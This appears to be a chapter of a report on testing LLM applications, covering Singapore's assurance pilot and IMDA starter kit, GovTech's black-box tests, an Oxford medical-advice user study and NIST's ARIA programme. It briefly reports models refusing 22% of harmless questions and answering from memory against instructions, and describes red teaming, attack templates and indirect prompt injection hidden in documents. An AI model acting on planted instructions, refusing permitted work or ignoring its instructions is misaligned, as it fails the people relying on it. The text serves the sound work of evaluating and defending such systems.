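A later case shows how much the choice of what to test can matter. JobStreet, a job site owned by the Australian company SEEK, has a feature that tells job seekers how well they fit an advertised post and how to stand out. The firm AIDX Tech tested it in 2026, under the pilot's successor. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, only "validated" candidates receive the advice, and the test did not cover the separate Candidate Validation System that decides who they are.

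This may have been reasonable, since the purpose was to test the part that uses a language model. But if the validation system wrongly turned away many people with foreign qualifications, they would never see the advice, and the test could still find the advice accurate and fair. Readers can see this gap only because the case study states it.

AIDX's bias test was in one respect more informative than New York's impact ratio. AIDX copied invented candidate profiles and changed one attribute, such as race or gender, but kept the qualifications the same. If the advice changes, the attribute is a likely cause. Language models can also respond to small differences in wording, so AIDX reworded the profiles several times to separate the two effects. It used about 5,000 profiles to test for bias in five categories: race, gender and sexuality, language, education, and the prestige of past employers.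 It did not test age, nationality, marital status or disability. Because the candidates were invented, the results can't show how the feature has treated JobStreet's real users.

SEEK also ran the tests. It combined profiles written by AIDX with real job advertisements, put them through the system, and sent the outputs to AIDX as data files. This protected SEEK's users and software, but AIDX had to trust SEEK to use the right version and return every output. Nothing suggests that SEEK did otherwise, but an outsider who doubted the company would want the tester to run the system itself, or at least to see its logs.

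Limited access also made some outputs hard to interpret. The case study warns that a crash or time-out can look like a deliberate refusal, so testers may be unable to tell whether a safeguard worked or the software failed. Even with the work divided this way, AIDX spent 40 working days on the project and SEEK spent four.

### Methods, judges and obstacles

According to the AI Verify Foundation, ten of the pilot's 17 cases used simulation, nine used test data made for the particular application, seven used red teaming and five used benchmarks. Many combined several methods. Benchmarks were used least because no standard set of questions can check answers drawn from a company's internal documents. They were more useful for general problems such as toxic language. In one case, the testers used a metric from regulation, calculating impact ratios by sex and race for a tool that screens job candidates.

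Most pairs used both language models and people to score the results. The text of the pilot's report gives 14 cases with LLM judges and 13 with human review, but its table reverses the two numbers. The text and table also differ on rule-based scoring, such as the hospital's scripts, with counts of ten and nine. People often scored small tests themselves or checked a sample of the LLM judges' decisions.

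Testers often score "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer agrees with the source documents, but the result can depend on which version of the metric they use. Some versions require the documents to support the answer, and others require only that the documents don't contradict it. If a chatbot states that a lounge opens at 5 a.m. and the documents don't mention opening hours, the answer fails the first version and passes the second. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC, adds in the same report that an LLM judge may be biased when it belongs to the same family of models as the system it scores, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. Later government tests of agents measured how often LLM judges were right, but the pilot did not.

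Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. Tests of that size can find common faults but will often miss rare ones. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, writes in the report that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The correct number is about 92,000 if each prompt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing the failure. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure even once is only 63%.

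The most common obstacle, reported in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or making suitable test data. Five cases involved trouble with the technical connection to the application or its speed, and five involved trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security. Detailed traces of what happened inside the application were missing in four cases, it was hard to get enough of the experts' time in four, and the same input produced different results on different runs in three.

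That problem is probably more common than the four cases without traces suggest. A team that planned to examine only final answers would have had no reason to ask for traces, so it wouldn't have noticed they were missing. Developers also have to set up the software to record intermediate results before the test, since a tester can't read results that were never recorded. Changi General Hospital could get its list of facts by editing a prompt, but other applications may need rebuilding.

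### Why the pilot cannot show what outside testing finds

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. The published case studies describe risks, methods, costs and difficulties, with a few general observations, but the deployers and testers kept the numerical results. The pilot therefore can't show how many faults the outside firms found, how serious they were, or whether anyone fixed them. It also didn't compare outside testing with internal testing, so even a full list of faults would not show how many the deployers' own staff would have missed.

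The secrecy probably helped attract participants. Unlike an employer in New York, a bank or hospital in the pilot could let an outsider look for faults without having to publish a bad result, and could then describe the method in useful detail. Some participants still withheld their names or what their applications did.

The evidence for the pilot's recommendations is uneven. The hospital's case supports interim checks well, because the logic is easy to follow and the case study reports that the application's correct recommendations sometimes hid wrong facts. The claim that outside testing builds justified trust has much weaker support, because it comes from organisers who want a market for such testing and from participants that include the firms selling it.

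### From pilot to sandbox and accreditation

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes that each project lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study. Despite its name, the sandbox provides no software environment for the tests, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval. An application must involve something new to the organisers, such as an industry or type of risk.

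Results are still confidential to the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share the results and the regulator agrees. The foundation introduces possible partners, and the deployer and tester then choose each other through commercial discussions. In 2025 the organisers were working on partial funding for deployers that had to pay a tester.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, including those in the pilot, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). *Case Study Compendium* (AI Verify Foundation, 2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026, so the programme had grown more slowly than readers might infer from the total. Changi General Hospital returned with a second application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. This time Guardrails AI did the testing.

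The organisers have also started to assess the testers. On 14 October 2026 they named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). All five took part in the pilot. The same day IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, a companion to its January guide for other language-model applications.

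The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity to do the work, but not its independence from the client. Accreditation lasts 12 months and applies to a defined range of tests. The foundation states that it does not guarantee the safety of any system an accredited firm has tested.

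## Singapore's guide to testing outputs and components

In January 2026, IMDA published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide based on lessons from Singapore's pilot, comments from more than 60 companies, and the work of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds software for the public service. The guide explains how to test an application before launch, first by checking its final answers and then by checking its individual parts. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, including invented facts (hallucination); bias in decisions; undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crimes; leaks of sensitive data; and adversarial prompts written to override an application's safeguards.

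A team first chooses the risks that matter and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the outputs and the components, and judges the results.

### Risks and pass marks

To choose the risks, the team lists what people will use the application for and asks what could go wrong in each case. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage. Inaccuracy matters for both uses, and bias matters for triage because the chatbot might recommend less care for some groups. IMDA treats data leaks and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because only staff use the chatbot. That seems too relaxed for a hospital, where many staff are not allowed to see every record and an uploaded document can contain harmful instructions. IMDA does advise a small test even for risks that seem minor.

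The pass mark, or threshold, can be absolute or comparative. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, IMDA wants no failures on the benchmark. For other risks, the application might have to do at least as well as the people who used to do the job, a competing product, its own previous version or the underlying model on its own. No pass mark suits every application, so each organisation sets its own. IMDA wants teams to set it before testing so that they don't adjust it to fit the results. They may change it afterwards if they document the evidence for the change.

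Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires safe responses to 95% of them, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still meet that threshold. For this reason, even a single failure on a high-stakes subject needs to be investigated and fixed, whatever the overall score.

### What the output tests measure

The simplest output test of accuracy compares each answer with an expected one. For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two figures:

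precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose the expected answer about a blood thinner contains five claims, and the hospital chatbot makes four, of which three are correct. Its precision is 75% (three of the four claims it made) and its completeness is 60% (three of the five expected). A hospital needs both figures, because leaving out the exception for kidney disease can be as dangerous as getting it wrong. The tester also asks questions outside the chatbot's subject to check that it declines to answer them.

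IMDA describes two kinds of test for bias. A perturbation test changes one detail that should not matter, as AIDX did with its invented job candidates. A parity test compares results across groups, and some versions use information that New York's impact ratio leaves out. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group are qualified. It recommends 50 men and 50 women, so the impact ratio is 1. But it recommends 45 of the 50 qualified men (90%) and only 30 of the 50 qualified women (60%). To make this comparison, somebody must first decide who is qualified, and that decision may itself be unfair.

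To test for undesirable content and data leaks, the tester measures how often the application produces forbidden material and how hard that material is to obtain. The tester also sends legitimate requests, because an application that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For adversarial prompts, testers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. Some attacks come directly from the user. Others are indirect prompt injections, which the tester simulates by hiding an instruction in a document and then asking an innocent question that makes the application read the document.

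### Two ways to test a component

IMDA recommends testing components to find the cause of a bad output and to find faults even when the output is good. The tester can run a component in isolation, for example by giving the retrieval step questions and reading what it returns, or compare the whole system with and without the component (ablation testing).

The table shows which parts the guide covers for each risk. "Full" means the chapter on that risk gives a procedure, and "brief" means it has a short note or points to another chapter.

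| Risk | Input filter | System prompt | Model | Knowledge base and retrieval | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | – | – | Full | Full | – |
| Bias in decisions | Brief | Brief | Brief | – | – |
| Undesirable content | Full | Brief | – | Brief | Full |
| Data leaks | Brief | Full | – | Brief | Brief |
| Adversarial prompts | Full | Brief | – | Brief | – |

The model test for inaccuracy checks whether the model sticks to the documents it receives. IMDA's summary also lists output filters under adversarial prompts, but the chapter on that risk has no test for them. The chapter on data leaks warns that a model may repeat data it memorised in training, but offers only remedies, such as retraining or replacing the model.

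The system prompt is the main example of testing with and without a component. Suppose a tester sends the hospital chatbot 200 improper requests for patients' phone numbers, and the chatbot reveals 40 numbers without the system prompt and 10 with it. The prompt helps, but it needs strengthening, perhaps with examples of the data to protect. If it had increased the leaks, the builders might have had to redesign it completely. The tester must also check legitimate requests, because the same instructions could stop a nurse from getting a number she needs.

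A part that works well when tested alone may fail on the inputs it receives from other parts. Removing one part at a time, as IMDA suggests, can make a useful part look unnecessary if another part does the same job. Suppose the input and output filters would each stop the same 100 dangerous exchanges. Removing one filter would let none of them through, but removing both could let through all 100. Testers should therefore also remove overlapping parts together.

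### Testing retrieval

Engineers call the combination of a document search and a language model retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the part that searches is the retriever. To test it, the tester reuses the questions from the output test, records the passages that come back, and compares them with the passages that should have come back:

precision = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved

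recall = relevant passages retrieved ÷ all relevant passages

Suppose two passages are relevant to the blood-thinner question, one giving the general rule and the other giving the exception for kidney disease. The retriever returns five passages, including the rule but not the exception. Its precision is 1 in 5, or 20%, and its recall is 1 in 2, or 50%. The missing exception is a more serious problem than the four irrelevant passages, because the model can't use a passage it doesn't receive.

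IMDA recommends prioritizing recall at first, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) provides some evidence against relying on this ability. It tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 82% to 92% correctly when given documents containing the answer, but only 20% to 33% when the documents also included distractors. The second set of documents also limited the amount of useful evidence, so the distractors may not explain the whole drop. IMDA also warns that high recall with poor answers may mean the model is receiving too much irrelevant material.

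It can be hard to know which passages the retriever should have found. One shortcut is to write each question from a particular passage and treat that passage as the only right one, but this is inaccurate if another passage also answers the question. If there is no list of right passages, an LLM judge can assess whether each retrieved passage is relevant. This measures precision but not recall, because it doesn't cover relevant passages that the retriever missed.

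A separate test measures grounding, the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support. If recall is high and grounding is low, the model had the right material but ignored or misread it. IMDA suggests writing firmer instructions in the system prompt or giving the model less material.

### Correct answers from the wrong place

Suppose a tester asks the hospital chatbot 100 questions, each with one right document in the knowledge base. The chatbot answers 90 correctly, but the retriever finds the right document for only 70.

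| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document found | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Right document not found | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

So 22 correct answers did not come from the right document. The output test counts them as successes because it compares only the final answer with the expected one. The model may have learned these answers in training, found them in other documents or guessed.

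Models sometimes answer from memory even when told not to. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave eleven models 445 factual questions, each with five randomly chosen documents, and told them to use only the documents. A model that followed this instruction would have answered almost no questions correctly. The models' scores ranged from 0.3% to 28.8%.

This does little harm as long as the hospital's protocols agree with general medical knowledge. But if the hospital changes its protocols and the retriever misses the new versions, the model may give the old answers based on what it learned in training. If the changes affected all 22 questions, accuracy would fall from 90% to 68% with no change to the software. Replacing the model could also change the score, because another model may have learned different things. The risk would be lower if the 22 answers came from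 other documents that were also correct and up to date, which would mean the tester's list of correct documents was incomplete.

Judging by the table, improving the search would probably help more than improving the model. The chatbot is right 97% of the time when it has the right document and 73% when it doesn't, and eight of the ten wrong answers followed a failed search.

The tester could investigate the 22 answers by removing the relevant documents and asking the questions again. KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, automates a similar test. It writes questions from a knowledge base, removes the information one piece at a time, and checks whether the model still answers.

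### Testing filters

Filters can be rule-based or use a classifier. A rule-based filter looks for listed words and patterns. It can catch disguised spellings by measuring the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. For example, "hate" and "h8te" are one change apart. A classifier is a trained model that judges the whole text. Some classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe". Others return a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the filter blocks the text.

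A filter produces a false negative when it misses harmful content and a false positive when it blocks harmless content. IMDA advises testers to collect both kinds of error from the output tests and check the score the classifier gave in each case. Suppose the hospital's input filter blocks messages that score 0.8 or more. If a harmful message scored 0.7, the classifier detected the danger but the threshold was too high. If it scored 0.1, the classifier failed to detect the danger, and the hospital may need a second filter or a new rule.

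Lowering the filter's threshold usually blocks more harmless messages too. Suppose lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the share of harmful messages missed from 20% to 10% but raises the share of harmless messages blocked from 1% to 5%. In a test with 100 messages of each kind, the filter then catches ten more harmful messages and wrongly blocks four more harmless ones. But if only one real message in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 messages include 100 harmful ones, and the same change catches ten more of those while wrongly blocking about 4,000 more harmless messages.

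IMDA suggests comparing thresholds by plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows the share of harmful messages caught against the share of harmless ones blocked at each threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect filter and about 0.5 for one that blocks messages at random.

Collecting errors from output tests can overlook failures in the input filter. If the filter misses a dangerous message but the model refuses to answer it, the final output is safe and the tester doesn't record the miss. To measure how often the filter misses, testers need to send a full set of harmful and harmless messages directly to it. For data leaks, IMDA suggests reusing the whole output test set in this way.

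The choice of judge can also hide errors. IMDA mentions Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, both as a filter and as a judge of test results. If an application used the same version for both, any harmful answer that got past the filter would probably get past the judge, and the application would seem almost perfectly safe. Another judge might score the same answers differently. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three safety classifiers score the same answers to questions about financial crime, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% as unsafe, Llama Guard 17.2% and the Allen Institute's WildGuard 23.0%.

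### Why good parts can make a bad system

The scores of the separate parts do not determine the score of the whole system. Suppose a correct answer requires the retriever to find the right document and the model to read it correctly, and each part fails on 5% of cases. The system fails on 5% of cases if both parts fail on the same ones, 10% if they never fail on the same one, and 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) if their failures are independent.

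When two filters do the same job, however, harmful content gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 5%, together they miss between 0% and 5%. Both calculations assume that the parts behave in the system as they did when tested separately.

An and colleagues found that this assumption can fail badly for safety. They put 5,592 harmful questions to their eleven models, with and without five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In eight models, retrieval greatly increased the share of unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful passages explain only part of this, since about 95% of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer. Even with safe passages, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. Sometimes a model misused harmless information, such as when one used a passage about police GPS trackers to advise on escaping a pursuit. In other cases, the model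 added dangerous information that wasn't in the passages.

Retrieval can also make a system look safer than it is. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers with retrieved passages, but it was bad at using the passages and refused 22% of harmless questions even though they contained the answers. Most of the attack prompts designed for Llama-3-8B without retrieval stopped working when the model used retrieval. A safety test of the bare model can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risks of the system with retrieval.

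Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes more carefully. They asked five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. This extends the with-and-without test by varying only what the model receives. All five models were least safe when the documents included the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, one was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Qwen was the third safest model without documents and the least safe with relevant ones.

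Random documents produced the safest results, partly because the models replied that the documents did not contain the information. This protection is weak because the same question may get a harmful answer when the search improves. The experiment was run once, on small models, with no filters or safety instructions. An and colleagues also tested larger models, but theirs date from 2024 or earlier, so neither set of percentages is a good guide to current commercial systems. The case for testing the model together with its documents doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Such testing is a practical way to apply IMDA's suggestion that an application should be at least as safe as the model on its own.

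### GovTech's tests of whole applications

GovTech had already drawn a similar conclusion. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) argue for testing the finished application as a black box because its parts can change the safety of the model. They cite An and colleagues on retrieval, and a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues that found further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2024) and Lu and colleagues (2025) for the claim that small changes to a system prompt or its length can make an application less safe.

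The evidence about length is less clear than that summary suggests. Lu and colleagues studied long inputs in general, and the random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench* lengthened the inputs without making the models less safe. The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length.

Goh and colleagues start with a list of risks suited to the organisation. GovTech's own list has three groups: undesirable content, specialised advice (legal, financial or medical) and political content, which could make the public service look partisan. Developers provide one connection to the whole application, and the tester sends prompts through it automatically. The safety score is the share of safe responses. Testers often use refusal as a proxy for safety, because a chatbot that handles refunds may be expected not to discuss self-harm at all, even supportively.

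GovTech staff designed and ran a pilot of the method inside their own organisation. They tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by adding attack templates to the basic set. They report that the tests revealed risks early and increased confidence in the chatbots, but they give no scores. The pilot shows that the method is workable, but it offers little independent evidence about the chatbots because GovTech was testing its own products. They caution that a perfect score does not prove that there is no risk. An application with a poor score can sometimes still be released, because measures such as a user login can reduce the danger. The score also doesn't measure whether the application is useful.

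A black-box test captures how components affect one another, which testing each component separately misses. But it can't show which component caused a failure, or which correct answers came from the wrong source. For applications where mistakes have serious consequences, IMDA's combination of output and component tests is better than black-box testing alone.

### How many prompts it takes to find a rare failure

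Even tens of thousands of prompts can miss a rare failure. In a footnote, IMDA repeats the mistaken figure from the pilot's report that roughly 10,000 prompts can detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If each prompt has an independent chance p of causing a failure, the chance that n prompts cause none is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

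For a failure rate of 0.01%, p is 0.0001, so 10,000 prompts give a chance of about 63%, as before. To reach 99.99%, the chance of seeing none must fall to 0.0001:

n = ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,099

| True failure rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Prompts for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

The figure of 10,000 is about right for a failure rate of 0.1%, which is ten times the rate IMDA gives. Correcting the mistake strengthens IMDA's main point that sending huge numbers of prompts is an impractical way to find rare failures, and that red teaming should look for them deliberately.

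In practice, a test may need even more prompts. Prompts made from the same template are not independent. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts average 21 versions of each basic one, so they cover far fewer than 33,600 distinct situations. The judge may also miss failures. If it misses one in five, the number of prompts needed rises from 92,099 to about 115,000.

Smaller tests leave much more room for error, so a threshold of zero failures on a benchmark is much less strict than it sounds. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If 50 representative prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 200 prompts, it could be about 1.5%.

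### What the guide leaves open

The January guide covers applications that generate text. IMDA left methods for testing agents to later work, and its companion kit followed in October.

The guide devotes one page to testing after release. IMDA recommends a small repeat test at scheduled reviews, new test questions when users report problems, and a repeat of the original benchmarks after a major change, such as a new model or system prompt. The guide lets each organisation decide how often to hold the reviews and sets no score at which to withdraw an application. Component tests can reduce the work, since a new search method clearly requires new retrieval tests. But the experiments with retrieved documents show why the team should also repeat the safety tests on the whole application.

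IMDA also doesn't specify who should do the testing. It wrote the guide for developers, internal testing teams and outside firms, and it doesn't require any of them to be independent. An outsider can run many of the output tests through the public chat window, but component tests usually require the retrieved passages, the filters' scores and permission to switch parts off, which a tester can get only with the developer's or deployer's help.

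The ready-made tests are mainly useful for testing outputs. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the guide's tests available in Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software. They cover all of the five risks except bias. Each test sends prompts and scores the responses. The accuracy tests consist of 17,487 general-knowledge questions and 276 questions about Singapore, so they can't show whether an application's own search works.

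## Testing with real users: a medical advice experiment and NIST's field tests

IMDA and GovTech test applications with prompts that testers write. In ordinary use, people decide for themselves what to type and what to do with the reply, and information can get lost in both directions. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or read good advice and not follow it. The most direct way to find these failures is to watch people use the system and check what they decide.

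Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, tested medical advice from LLMs with real users in a randomised experiment. They published the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

### Ten medical scenarios and four groups

The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and aimed for groups that resembled the national population. Each person played the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led to their choice.

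Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario suggested. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the combined list.

One group used a chatbot running GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used what they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards. They later added the tests of the models alone, to help explain the results.

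| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

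The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's answers would be right.

The experiment found no significant difference in the choice of care between any chatbot group and the control group. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, so the chatbots may have helped or harmed slightly.

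The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included one match, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because each answer was a single option. The gap there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

### Where the conversations went wrong

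Like the interim touchpoints in the Changi General Hospital case, the transcripts show what happened between the scenario and the final answer. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they received the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, so the larger drop came after the model had mentioned one.

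To see why, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Others focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail.

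Bean and colleagues give an extreme example of inconsistency. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The second answer was right because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. However, only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about this important warning sign, and the first person's failure to mention it may have contributed to the bad advice.

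Users also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another corrected Llama 3 when it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and reached the right conclusion.

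Thirty conversations are enough to show that these failures happen but not to estimate how often. The counts from all 1,800 chatbot responses are stronger evidence that information went missing at both points, though they depend partly on how accurately GPT-4o extracted the conditions from the conversations.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

The researchers then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but these scores had little relation to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

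Exam questions leave out both tasks that participants found hard. The question writer has already selected the important symptoms, and the model's answer counts as final, so nobody has to interpret it. Comparisons for individual scenarios are rough because some had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus). But adding more such questions still wouldn't test what users say or do.

To simulate patients, the researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions as the human participants. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the figures for real people.

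The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose wrongly. They did not reliably predict which scenarios real users would find hard. A ten-point higher score among simulated patients corresponded to an increase among real users of only two to three points for choosing care and about zero for naming conditions.

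A likely reason is that the simulated patient had the whole scenario and could turn it into a clear message. Real participants had it too, but they skimmed, guessed at what mattered or asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A simulator that leaves things out and misunderstands replies might imitate real users better, but someone would first have to study real users to learn which mistakes to copy.

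### What the result means for newer models

The three models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. A better model might ask about the missing symptom, which would address one of the two losses. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots that advise patients, treats a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning as a possible best reply to a vague description of symptoms. People might still not follow the advice. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better.

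*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a commercial product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. The study used written cases without real users, so the errors did not come from patients misunderstanding the advice. These percentages are not comparable with the Oxford experiment's results because the two studies used different scenarios.

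Huazhong University of Science and Technology's completed randomised trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, may provide a closer test of the Oxford result. It compares people who use an AI chatbot with people who use an ordinary internet search. If the chatbot users did better, the newer model could be the reason, but so could the scenarios or what the control group found online. The Oxford control group had the NHS website, which is a strong alternative to a chatbot.

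So far, the percentages apply to three old models and ten common conditions. The finding about method should hold for longer, because even a higher exam score doesn't measure what a patient will leave out.

### NIST's three levels of testing

The US standards agency NIST built a programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), that combines tests with and without users. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses set prompts to confirm an application's claimed capabilities. In red teaming, people try to make the application fail. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

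*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each of the three tasks was a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. A TV guide had to discuss a series without spoilers, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, which stood in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid stating false information confidently. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content.

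These substitutes let NIST use ordinary people as testers with little risk to them. However, a chatbot that doesn't reveal how *Friends* ends won't necessarily protect a medical record, so someone would have to test that separately.

The test materials NIST (2025) published show how much the levels differed. Model testing used only 16 prompts: three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. Red teamers were told to break the rules, for example by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a meal or trip of their own and talked with the application until they felt they had what they needed. They then rated it on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and reported how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

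In the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues checked people's decisions against an answer key and compared them with a control group's. NIST's field testers all used an application, and the questionnaire recorded their opinions and intentions. A traveller who believed a false timetable could therefore rate the planner as fully accurate. Annotators partly made up for this by reading the conversations, but they too judged what the application said, not how the trip turned out.

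### How the pilot turned conversations into scores

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring. The users' ratings came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Expert annotators also labelled the conversations, and NIST used no LLM judge. NIST converted every answer to a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. It then combined these scores in a tree, first into a score for each question, then for each group of judges, then for each level of testing. The overall score was the highest of the three level scores.

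| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task. The worst score came from a different level of testing in each column. This is evidence for using all three levels, but it is weak because the pilot was small and the scores have no margins of error.

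NIST's use of the median instead of the mean raised the TV guide's scores. Its field testers' ratings produced scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0 on five questions. NIST took the median, 5.00, and averaged it with the annotators' 3.58 to get a field-testing score of 4.29. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered that score to about 3.46, below the red-teaming score, and the overall score to 3.55. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the 5.00 may reflect dissatisfied users. But 5.00 is the midpoint of an evenly converted seven-point scale, so the typical tester may have been neutral.

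The meal planner is more informative because it did badly in model testing but much better with real users. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model handled scripted prompts poorly, or the prompts didn't resemble real use.

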